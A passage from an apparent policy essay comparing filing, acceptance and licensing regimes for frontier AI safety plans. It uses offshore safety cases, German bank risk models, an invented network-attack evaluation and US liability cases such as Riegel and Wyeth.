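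Three large oil companies had also begun to use safety cases worldwide. This is some evidence against minimal compliance, because a company that cared only about satisfying the British regulator could have used them only where Britain required them. But managers who had spent a great deal on safety cases had reason to say they were worth the money. The researchers estimated that complying with the regulations would cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

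**HSE's reviewers found weaknesses in companies' safety cases.** By the end of March 1995, they had raised 13 issues that a company had to resolve before HSE could accept its case, and 575 more that might prevent acceptance. Companies had satisfactorily resolved most of these issues, and the resulting changes included new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes. The problems were in documents that companies knew a regulator would examine, so many would presumably have remained under a filing-only model too.

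HSE thought that expecting a review might have affected companies as much as the review itself. Some managers agreed that knowing HSE would test their case had led to useful arguments inside the company. The process seems to have encouraged these managers to use their judgement, at least while they were still seeking approval.

**Some workers misunderstood who was responsible for safety cases.** More than one in five believed that HSE had to produce them, and almost one in four thought they were HSE's instructions to companies. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring Robens' fear directly. However, a worker can be wrong about who writes a safety case and still know that it is his job to keep a valve shut. The researchers also had no figures from before the regulations, when workers may have been just as confused.

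When the researchers asked workers about the requirement for every installation to have an accepted safety case, 72% said that it made them more confident that risks were under control, and only eight people felt less confident. HSE treated this as good news, and it may have been, but complacent workers would have given the same answer. More than 80% also said that managers and workers paid more attention to safety than before 1988, which suggests that they were not complacent, although the memory of Piper Alpha could explain the increased attention as well as the regulations could.

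HSE chose 13 safety cases that contained enough data and used them to estimate how many people would die on those installations in an average year. The estimated total fell from 4 before the planned improvements to 1.19 after them, a drop of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

HSE warned that the regulations were probably not the only cause, because companies were also responding to Piper Alpha, other laws and commercial pressures. The figures were also forecasts rather than counts of deaths. They came from documents that companies had written to win HSE's acceptance, so the companies had an incentive to be optimistic about their own improvements.

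The evaluation also came too early to test the critics' main prediction, that care declines after approval. The researchers interviewed managers between February and April 1995, and companies had until the end of November to get their cases accepted. The study therefore mostly describes companies that were still trying to convince a regulator or had only recently done so. Even a clear fall in accidents in later years could have had several causes, because the industry was also trying to cut costs and changing how it designed and built platforms.

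### The 800-page safety case

In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018) described a growing perception in the industry that safety cases no longer challenged companies' designs and working practices and had become a "tick box" exercise to satisfy the regulator. They considered such an exercise ill-advised at best and dangerous at worst. Both worked in Aberdeen for the consultancy ERM.

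They reported that a safety case could be 800 to 1,000 pages long. The description of the safety management system alone might take up more than 100 pages. Workplace rules required a document about explosions to cover room temperatures and washbasins too.

They attribute this length to the approval process. The document must contain everything each of the regulator's specialists needs. The pressure systems specialist wants details of the relief valves, and the electrical specialist wants a diagram of the power supply. Each request is reasonable, but together they produce a document the crew is unlikely to read. A company that wrote only for its own crew would have no reason to put all this in one place.

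If this is right, the specialists who write and check the safety case may take over thinking about major hazards from the people on the platform. That would weaken the company's judgement in the way critics fear, even if the specialists worked for the company.

Thompson and Taylor argued from experience, without a survey or accident figures. They wrote that after accepting a safety case, the regulator could comment only on material changes or on a company's failure to follow the case, which overlooks the regulator's power to direct a revision. They did not want to abolish safety cases, and accepted that writing one while designing an installation reduces the risk of a major accident. Their main suggestion was a short version for the crew. Managers had also complained about paperwork in 1995, and the number of regulations had since grown from 17 to 41, so the growth in regulations may explain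 as much of the problem as the need for the regulator's acceptance does.

### Planning without a regulator's approval

Fourteen American states adopted toxic chemical laws that required factories to study their processes and set goals for reducing pollution, but generally didn't make them carry out their plans. These laws provide evidence about what mandatory planning can achieve by itself.

In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without laws requiring pollution-reduction plans. Factories that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by more than the others, by roughly 30%, and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. The benefit seems to have faded after about six years.

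This is good evidence against the idea that companies do only what a regulator will insist on. If plans in the United States lost their effect even without a demanding approval process, regulators' acceptance may not be why British safety cases seemed stale by 2018. Instead, people may learn most from a plan the first time they write it.

The study is a limited guide to catastrophic risks. The factories reported their own releases, and the states that passed these laws may have differed from the rest in ways that are hard to measure. Using fewer chemicals can save a factory money every year, while a precaution against a rare disaster usually looks like a pure cost until the disaster happens. Companies may therefore need less pressure to carry out a pollution plan than a safety plan.

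### German banks and their approved risk models

German banks offer the closest test of a risk document that a company writes itself and an official must approve. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, known as capital, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers fail to repay. After a reform, a bank could calculate how much capital it needed either by a standard method or by using its own statistical models to estimate how risky its loans were. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital, so they gained from estimates that made their loans look safe.

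Supervisors had to certify each model before a bank could use it, and they delayed approval until they were comfortable that the model was reliable. Because they did this for one group of loans at a time, some loans came under the new method earlier than others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual loans to study the effects in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*.

They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more where they had more to gain. In an earlier version of their paper, *The limits of model-based regulation*, the models' predicted default rates (the share of borrowers expected to fail to repay) were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. For example, if a model predicted that 10 borrowers in 1,000 would default, 15 to 20 actually would. Loans that banks made under the new method defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans,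 yet the banks counted them as less risky when calculating how much capital they needed.

The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. They apparently still judged risk for themselves, but gave the regulator a more convenient assessment than the one they used in their own business. Critics of approval often claim both that companies write what will pass and that approval stops them from thinking. The study supports the first claim but counts against the second. It does not address whether approval protects a company from paying damages.

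An AI developer could be similarly tempted to choose a test for dangerous abilities that produces low scores, if high scores trigger expensive safeguards. A regulator might accept that test if it looked technically sound. Behn and colleagues concluded that sophisticated rules may have undesired effects when strategic misbehaviour by firms is hard to detect. AI testing seems at least as hard for an outsider to check as a bank's loan model.

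But the study does not show that certification caused the underreporting, or that banks would have reported more honestly if they had only had to file their models. The banks' estimates affected their capital requirements only under the new method, so they gained a reason to underreport at the same time as they came to need approval. If they had only had to file, they would have had the same reason to underreport and no official to persuade. The study does show that careful officials can approve a model that is skewed in the bank's favor, which is a serious warning for supporters of regulator approval.

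None of these studies isolates the effect of approval. That would require comparing two groups of similar companies that wrote the same kind of plan and had the same reasons to distort the truth, with only one group having to wait for an official's decision. A government could create this comparison by phasing in approval for AI developers, much as German supervisors certified one group of loans at a time, and recording how each company behaved before and after the requirement applied to it. But there are so few frontier developers that even this experiment might not give a clear answer.

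## One frontier AI safety plan under filing, acceptance and licence

Until a government runs such an experiment, the easiest way to compare filing, acceptance and licensing is to follow one plan through each. This section uses an invented plan that contains a mistake.

### The plan and its mistake

Suppose a developer fears that its models could help criminals break into company networks. Under its safety plan, staff test each model before release by having it attack a simulated network ten times. If the model completes the attack in three or more runs, the developer releases it only to security firms it has vetted. Otherwise, anyone can use it. The plan also says the developer will repeat the test "as appropriate".

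A new model completes the attack in two runs, so the developer releases it to the public, running it on the company's own computers. Two weeks later, outside researchers publish better tools for directing the model. The tools help it keep notes and recover from errors, and with them it completes the attack in five runs out of ten.

Luck could explain the first score. Suppose the model's true success rate is 40%, well above the plan's limit. If the runs are independent, its chance of exactly *k* successes in ten runs is C(10, *k*) × 0.4<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.6<sup>10−*k*</sup>, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which runs succeed. This comes to 0.6% for no successes, 4.0% for one and 12.1% for two. Added together, these give about a 17% chance, or one in six, that the restriction would not apply.

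The test can also lead the developer to restrict a model needlessly. A model that succeeds on only 20% of attempts would score three or more on about 32% of tests.

If the developer kept the limit at 30% but ran the test 40 times, the more dangerous model would pass only about 7% of the time, and with 100 runs less than 2%. But a developer that ran three sets of ten and reported only the lowest score would let the same model through about 42% of the time. A good plan therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance. Real runs may also fail for a shared reason, such as a badly worded instruction, and then the developer learns less from ten runs than these figures suggest.

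Poor tools could also explain the first score, and more runs with the same tools would not rule that out, because they would only measure more precisely how the model performs with those tools. The score of five does not prove that the new tools mattered either, since a model with an unchanged success rate of 40% would score five or more about 37% of the time. The test needs to be run many more times with each set of tools.

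A regulator would need different expertise to check each of the two explanations. Any statistician could object to the ten runs after reading the plan, but the regulator could find out that the tools were poor only if it had people who could build better ones.

### Filing in California and the EU

Under California's SB 53, the developer alone decides whether to release the model. A statistician who read the developer's published report on the model might object to the ten runs, if the report included that number, but the developer would not have to answer her.

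After the release, the developer's obligations depend largely on the wording of its own plan. If it had promised to repeat the test whenever better tools appeared, and to restrict the model if the score reached three, SB 53 would now require it to keep that promise. But "as appropriate" commits it to so little that it could argue it was still following its plan even if it had never tried the new tools.

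The developer can correct the plan without asking anyone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an early federal draft that would require developers to review their plans every year and publish material changes within 30 days. It finds that these requirements closely track the state laws.

An auditor might help, but of the three state frontier laws, only Illinois's requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed its plan would also find nothing wrong here, because the developer did the ten runs it promised and obeyed the result.

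In the EU, the AI Office receives the plan but doesn't have to approve it. The office is part of the European Commission, which has had powers since August 2026 to enforce the AI Act, the law behind the code of practice. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. An official could therefore ask why the developer settled for ten runs, but the developer could release the model before being asked.

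### Approval before each release

The American AI Security Act would require a government review before developers release certain powerful models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to the models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could then generally release the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations.

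In the hypothetical case, NSA staff would get the model before the public. They could run the test a hundred times and try their own tools. If they recommended restricting the model to vetted security firms, the developer would have to comply, even though its plan allowed a public release.

This is closer to a licence than to acceptance, because the agency reviews a model rather than a plan. None of the main federal bills would have a regulator accept a developer's plan the way Britain accepts an offshore safety case. Under acceptance, a regulator would examine the ten-run rule before the developer used it, and could send it back. But once the regulator accepted the rule, the developer would apply it alone. The regulator might never see the score of two, because a model with that score needs no decision.

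Under either kind of approval, the regulator might not learn of the score of five. The American AI Security Act would require a fresh review after a substantial modification, but the researchers have changed only the tools around the model. A regulator that had accepted the plan would depend on the developer to report the problem, unless its rules required retesting. A full licence would be more flexible, because the regulator could add a condition as soon as it learned of the new score.

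Some bills in Congress go further towards licensing. A 2024 bill, now defunct, would have created a federal office to evaluate models for national security risks and barred developers from deploying risky ones, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, that would task the Department of Energy with approving models before they reach the market.

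None of this is law. The American AI Security Act has gone to two House committees, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. For now, federal review is voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to ML Strategies, the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Gottheimer (2026) complained that a purely voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth".

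Yet the government has kept models from the public without a licensing law. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days that June because of the US government.

### When the regulator misses its deadline

The American AI Security Act would also let a developer release its model if the government failed to complete the review in time. This protects a careful developer from delays at an understaffed agency. A British oil company, by contrast, has to wait for a decision on a new platform.

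Suppose the NSA has only two people who understand simulated network attacks, and both are busy with another company's model. When the deadline passes, the developer releases its model with a score of two. The public may believe that the model passed a review, and the developer can truthfully say that the NSA had it for two months without objecting. An official with doubts she couldn't prove could also avoid putting her name to a decision simply by letting the deadline pass.

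The delay may help even if nobody at the agency reads the file. The researchers published their tools two weeks after the release. If they could have developed the tools on older models, they would have published them halfway through a 30-day review, and the developer would have learned of the problem while it could still keep the model private. If they needed the new model, the review would only have postponed the discovery.

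Two changes would make this kind of approval less misleading. The government could disclose when a model has been released without review, so that nobody mistakes a missed deadline for a favourable decision. It could also pause the review deadline while it waits for information, so that a developer gains nothing by answering slowly.

### A power to stop without a duty to approve

A legislature can instead let the developer release the model and give officials the power to intervene. The main example is the FRONTIER Act (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. Developers would publish their plans without needing approval, though the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the plans' contents.

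The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

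If the invented developer were this large, the verifier could criticise the ten-run rule in one of its regular reports. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do, and the verifier another seven to say whether that was enough. None of this would delay a release. If the verifier concluded, after the better tools appeared, that its favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the developer and the department. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

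These deadlines start when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so a verifier that never tried the new tools would not miss any deadline. However, the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a strong reason to look for problems. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions. The verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

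The Secretary could then issue an emergency order. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and would not need a full technical assessment first. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Either could restrict a model to particular users, as the developer's own plan would have done at a score of three. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

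The Secretary could act only after finding a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Five successful attacks on a simulated company network might not be enough to show such a risk. The score could therefore be high enough for a careful developer to restrict the model but too low for the Secretary to act, which would leave the decision with the developer.

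Officials using this power would have no earlier approval of the model to defend, as with the prohibition notices that Robens proposed. But before licensing a verifier, Commerce would have to find every element of the verifier's own plan adequate, including its tests and methods. If those methods relied on ten runs, the government would therefore have endorsed the use of ten runs.

The FRONTIER Act would also make these emergency orders the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to keep a model offline because of such a risk would have to give written reasons and say what would end the restriction.

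Trahan has been rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in place, but ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require more incident reports, and audits of AI systems that help build new models, and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. No reported change would make a developer wait for approval.

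Under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal judge would have to decide what a rise from two to five meant after hearing experts from each side. This would protect the developer from a hasty official, but the model might stay available during the case.

The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Those incidents must occur outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A score of five on a test would therefore not trigger this power, although a real break-in by the same model might.

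The table compares four ways of handling the invented case. The acceptance column assumes an AI law modelled on Britain's offshore rules.

| | Filing (SB 53) | Filing with a stop power (FRONTIER Act) | Acceptance of the plan | Approval of each model (American AI Security Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could challenge the ten runs before release?** | The developer's staff, and outsiders if they know the number | The developer's staff and the verifier | The regulator, before accepting the plan | The NSA, during its review |
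| **Who decides on the release?** | The developer | The developer | The developer, by applying the accepted plan | The NSA, unless it misses its deadline |
| **Who must notice the score of five?** | The developer, if its plan requires retesting | The developer and the verifier | The developer | The developer, since the review is over |
| **Who decides what happens next?** | The developer | The developer, unless the Secretary can show an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer must reduce the risk, and the regulator can step in | The developer, unless it substantially modifies the model |
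| **Must the plan go back to the regulator?** | No, but the developer publishes material changes | No, but the developer publishes and justifies material changes | Yes, for a material change | No, but a substantially modified model needs a new review |
| **Who owns the error?** | The developer | The developer, and the verifier if it missed the problem | The developer, though the regulator accepted a weak test | The developer and the NSA, or the developer alone if the deadline passed |

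If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, the score of five would have come too late in all four columns. Only people who looked at the model or the plan before release could have prevented the harm.

### Could a regulator judge this plan?

A regulator reviewing the plan could improve the ten-run rule with little effort and very little expertise. An official who knows basic statistics could ask for 100 runs, a fixed number of attempts and a record of every failed attempt. A developer would struggle to object to these requests.

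**Judging the tools takes staff who are harder to find.** Somebody has to spend days or weeks trying to make the model succeed at a harmful task. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. The NSA has people who break into networks for a living, so it may be one of the few agencies that could do this testing better than the developer. But the bill would also have the NSA judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is far from its usual work. The Department of Energy has expertise in supercomputing and national security research, according to Biometric Update, but less obvious experience of regulating fast-moving software companies.

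*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that standards bodies, national laboratories, and intelligence and health agencies jointly define, within six months, hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Developers would no longer each choose their own limit, but because the limit would be the government's, a developer whose model scored just below it could say that the government had set it in the wrong place.

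The number of reviews seems manageable. If six developers each released five models a year, an agency would do 30 reviews a year. At 30 days each, it would have two or three in progress at any time, or about five if it used every extension. Hiring reviewers would be harder, because the developers would want to hire the same people.

**Officials need to question the people who ran the tests.** A score of two looks much the same on paper whether the engineers tried one set of tools or twenty. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers prompt access to a developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and require the verifiers to report any important limits on that access. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would put independent examiners inside the companies, and notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories. An examiner working there could hear engineers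 complain about their tools and would then know what to ask. She might also start to see problems from the company's side, as Borthwick's critics feared would happen to officials who attended oil companies' meetings.

**A regulator who relies on the developer's tests will repeat their errors.** German supervisors certified banks' models after careful review, and the models still understated risk. The reviewer can avoid this by choosing some tests that the developer has not seen. Under the June executive order, the government is to develop classified benchmarks to decide which models its voluntary scheme covers. Keeping a test secret prevents developers from tuning their models to it, but also limits what they can learn from failing it. The Cato Institute's complaint that nobody knew what made some withheld models too dangerous illustrates this drawback of secrecy.

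**A model's abilities may change faster than the regulator can decide.** Thirty days is a short time to find everything that users might discover, yet a developer that released a model every two months could wait two months for a decision. The invented model's score changed in two weeks, though the model itself did not. Daniel Ho of Stanford University and two colleagues have written that testing before deployment "cannot identify all AI risks" on its own, according to Biometric Update. Ho wants lawmakers to combine it with reports of problems after release. For this mistake, a duty to repeat the test every month would probably do more good than a second month of review before release.

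On this evidence, a regulator could judge the plan's arithmetic now. To judge the tools, it would need to recruit people at least as good at attacking networks with AI as the developer's own testers. Until it can do so, its approval should cover only the parts of the plan it has been able to check.

### When a weak review is worse than none

A regulator that can't judge the tools may still do harm by approving the model. A hospital's security manager who reads that the NSA has reviewed the model may put off an expensive upgrade. Under a filing regime, she would know that no official had checked the developer's claims. Legislators may also think they have dealt with the problem and become less willing to fund a better regulator.

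The effect on the developer matters more, and it could outweigh the benefit of the review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer working alone would stop 80 of every 100 dangerous models, so 20 would reach the public. A weak regulator that caught 30% of those would stop another six and leave 14. But if the developer's staff relaxed and stopped only 70, the regulator would catch nine of the remaining 30, and 21 would reach the public, one more than without the review. With this much relaxation, the review would benefit the public only if the regulator caught more than a third of the models the developer missed.

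The calculation favours the regulator because it assumes that officials find some of the dangers the developer overlooks. A regulator that read only the developer's own test results might catch almost none of them, and then even a little complacency by the developer would leave the public worse off.

Supporters of approval reply that developers work differently when they have to persuade an outsider, even before the outsider reads anything. An engineer who has to defend ten runs in writing will probably do the binomial calculation herself, and may find that ten runs are too few. In the example, if preparing for the review led the developer to stop 90 dangerous models instead of 80, only seven would get past the same weak regulator and reach the public. HSE's 1995 evaluation gives this reply some support, since managers said that expecting HSE to test their safety cases had led to useful arguments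 inside their companies.

I find this reply convincing for the ten runs and much less so for the tools.

Having to persuade an outsider works best when the outsider can recognise a bad argument and is willing to reject it. Most of the improvement comes before the decision, but the better tools appeared two weeks after it. A developer that had to keep persuading someone, as the largest developers would under the FRONTIER Act, would have a reason to try the new tools even though nobody had approved the model. That would still depend on the verifier trying them too.

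## How courts treat a regulator's approval after harm

Suppose criminals use the hypothetical model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer for relying on only ten test runs. The developer responds that a regulator had accepted the ten-run test. In most American courts, this defense would help the developer but not win the case. Approval does sometimes defeat a claim altogether, which depends only partly on how carefully officials reviewed what they approved.

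### Approval as evidence of care

The general rule appears in the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the law that state courts have developed. Under section 288C of the second Restatement (1965), a company that complied with a statute or regulation may still have been negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Similarly, under section 4 of the third Restatement's volume on products liability (1998), a jury may consider a product's compliance with a safety standard but still find the product defective.

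Section 4 favours the injured person. A product that breaks a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, but one that complies can still be found defective. Courts treat official standards as a minimum, partly because officials usually write them for a whole industry and a company may later learn something the officials didn't know. The hospital could argue that a careful developer would have repeated its test when better tools came out, even if the accepted plan didn't clearly require it.

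The commentary on section 4 allows a court, as an exception, to treat compliance as conclusive if the standard is recent, addresses the very issue in dispute, and came out of a full, fair and expert process. Approval after a month of argument with the developer over the number of runs would come closer to meeting these conditions than approval given in an afternoon.

English courts have taken a similar view of licences. In *Barr v Biffa Waste Services* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that a landfill company's environmental permit was no defence when neighbours sued over the smell.

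Legislatures can change the rule. In 1995 Michigan protected drug makers from most product liability claims over FDA-approved drugs, unless the company had misled or bribed the agency. It repealed this protection in 2023. When California considered a defence for certified AI products, consumer lawyers objected that courts could already weigh compliance with good standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

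### A pacemaker and a catheter

State courts can apply their own rule only where federal law allows it. A 1976 federal statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. Two lawsuits against Medtronic, a device manufacturer, show that the effect of this bar depends heavily on what the FDA did.

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed a defective lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the lead because it was "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market. According to the Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), this kind of review took the FDA an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a full approval. The agency had told Medtronic not to treat its decision as an endorsement of the lead's safety. The Court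 let Lohr's claims against Medtronic go ahead.

In 1996, a Medtronic catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on the label. The FDA had given the catheter full approval after examining its design, manufacture and label and finding a reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court held, 8–1, that the family could not sue over the approved design or label.

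The majority first asked whether the federal government had set requirements for this particular device. The government had, because the FDA required Medtronic to make the catheter almost exactly as the approved application described it. The lead in Lohr's case had no such requirements, since the FDA had compared it with older products without formally reviewing its safety.

The Court then held that a claim for damages amounted to a state requirement, because a jury that awards damages for an unsafe design is in effect telling the manufacturer to use a different one. The majority also doubted that juries were well placed to do this, because a jury sees only the patient whom a device injured, while the FDA also has to consider the patients who would have died without it.

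Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, thought Congress passed the 1976 law to give patients more protection after a series of device failures, so it could hardly have meant to take away their right to sue. She quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who had written that even the most thorough review may miss a danger, so lawsuits provide a separate layer of protection. Her argument about purpose is persuasive, and even Justice Stevens, who voted with the majority, agreed with her account of the history. But he thought the words Congress chose went further than its members had foreseen.

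The ruling has two limits. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules, because such a claim adds nothing to what federal law already requires. If a similar statute covered AI, a hospital could presumably still sue a developer that had promised a hundred runs and done ten. The ruling also covers only devices with full approval, which were rare. In 2005 the FDA fully approved 32 devices and let 3,148 onto the market under the lighter procedure.

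The FDA's warning about Lohr's pacemaker lead resembles the disclaimer that Norway's offshore regulator attaches to its consents. But the Court based its decision on what officials had examined, so a regulator probably can't keep liability with a company through a disclaimer alone.

### Drugs, weedkiller and airbags

Prescription drugs are an exception to the pattern suggested by the two Medtronic cases, that a company becomes harder to sue the more deeply officials have reviewed its product. The FDA reviews new drugs at least as thoroughly as devices, but its approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A Vermont musician had lost her forearm after a nausea drug entered an artery during an injection. The FDA-approved label warned about this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. The Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict that the warning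 was inadequate.

One difference was that the drug statute had no clause displacing state requirements. Another was that FDA rules let a drug maker strengthen a warning first and get the agency's agreement afterwards. Wyeth could have escaped liability with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, but it had none. The Court added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor some 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers had better access to information about new risks. It treated a drug maker as responsible for its label both before and after approval.

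Two years later, the Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). The FDA reviews a generic drug much more lightly, mainly checking that it matches the original. But a generic manufacturer must use the original's label and can't strengthen a warning on its own. The Court held that patients therefore could not sue the manufacturer for failing to strengthen one. It admitted that this would make little sense to the patients, whose right to sue now depended on which version the pharmacist gave them.

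In the United States, a federal policy decision can protect a carmaker from liability even though officials don't approve car designs before sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, and the statute says that compliance does not exempt them from common-law liability. Yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because the government had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint.

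The latest case concerns Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. John Durnell used it for about 20 years, developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer, and persuaded a Missouri jury that Monsanto should have warned him. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient, glyphosate, was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved a label without a cancer warning. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), seven Supreme Court justices rejected his claim. A federal statute bars states from adding to federal labelling requirements, and Monsanto had to use the approved label until the EPA agreed to change it.

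This seems fair to the company in one respect. The majority observed that the law doesn't ordinarily punish people for doing what the government required of them. The EU's new product liability directive similarly provides a defence when a product is defective because it complied with legal requirements. But holding the company liable would be unfair only because it may not improve its label without permission, so the rule that restricts changes to the label also protects the company from liability for what the label leaves out.

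Justice Jackson replied that approval is only an official judgement, which may be wrong or become wrong as evidence changes. In 1999 the EPA approved the label of another Roundup product, then fined Monsanto because weedkiller could leak onto users who followed the directions. She also argued that the threat of lawsuits makes manufacturers keep looking for injuries from their products. The majority thought the EPA had enough other sources of information, since companies must report new evidence of harm and the agency must review each pesticide every 15 years. An AI regulator could hardly rely on reviews that infrequent.

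Monsanto had already settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), so forty years of official approval had not protected it from lawsuits. Law professor Michael Herz, who wrote the article, reads the ruling narrowly, as depending on one provision of one statute and leaving injured people free to sue on grounds other than the missing warning.

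| Product | What officials reviewed | Does the statute bar additional state requirements? | Could the injured person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker lead (1996) | Whether it matched older devices | Yes | Yes |
| Car without an airbag (2000) | Nothing in advance | Yes, but it also preserves common-law liability | No |
| Catheter (2008) | Safety, effectiveness and label | Yes | Only if the maker broke federal rules |
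| Original drug (2009) | Safety, effectiveness and label | No | Yes |
| Generic drug (2011) | Mainly whether it matched the original | No | Not over the warning |
| Weedkiller (2026) | Safety and label | Yes | Not over the warning |

The depth of review explains why the pacemaker lead and catheter cases came out differently, but it doesn't explain the other results. For the drug cases, a better explanation is whether the company could have made its product safer without anyone's permission. The wording of the statute matters at least as much. In the catheter case, the Supreme Court said that when Congress bars state "requirements", it will assume the word includes the duties behind claims for damages unless something indicates otherwise. Legislators who only want to spare AI developers fifty sets of state rules could therefore accidentally block the hospital's lawsuit.

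What an approval covers still depends on how much the regulator checked. The EPA reviews whether a pesticide is safe but not whether it works, and in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), farmers whose crops a pesticide had damaged were able to sue over the claims on its label. By the same reasoning, a regulator who had checked only a developer's arithmetic would have decided nothing about the developer's testing tools.

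The drug maker's position looks the most attractive for AI. A developer would need approval but could add safeguards immediately, as British oil companies can when a danger suddenly increases. After an accident, it could not easily claim that the approval had prevented it from adding them. A developer that had to wait for permission before changing its tests would have a much better excuse.

### When the government chose the design

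A different defence protects companies that build what the government ordered. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. Under the resulting test, which the Supreme Court restated in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a contractor has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor had warned the government of the dangers involved.

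The third condition gives the contractor a reason to be frank, because it loses the defence if it hides a known danger. Full FDA approval has no equivalent condition that a patient can use. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue a company under state law for deceiving the FDA, because punishing that deception was the agency's job. The contractor's rule is probably the better model for AI approval, because a regulator would depend heavily on the developer's account of its own tests.

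Lower courts have also asked how seriously officials considered the design. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), which concerned the deaths of Navy divers in a submarine's diving chamber, a federal appeals court refused to protect a contractor whose drawings the Navy had merely signed. The court reasoned that a rubber stamp left the design choices with the company. This supports the idea that closer review gives a company more protection from liability, at least in military contracts. On that approach, a thirty-minute approval like the one at Montara would give little protection.

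The Supreme Court confirmed in 2026 that the defence does not cover a company's own choices. A Taliban operative working for a contractor, Fluor, had killed five people in a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Six justices let an injured soldier sue Fluor. The Court explained that a contractor is protected only when the government directed the very thing the lawsuit challenges. For example, if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer is still responsible for how it builds the machine.

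The defence covers only work for the federal government, so a developer selling an ordinary commercial model couldn't use it. But it shows why it matters who wrote a safety plan. Under the acceptance model, the developer chooses its own tests, which is closer to the air conditioner case. Under a licence with detailed conditions, officials may have chosen the ten runs themselves, in which case the hospital's complaint is partly about the government's decision.

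### Licensed and still liable

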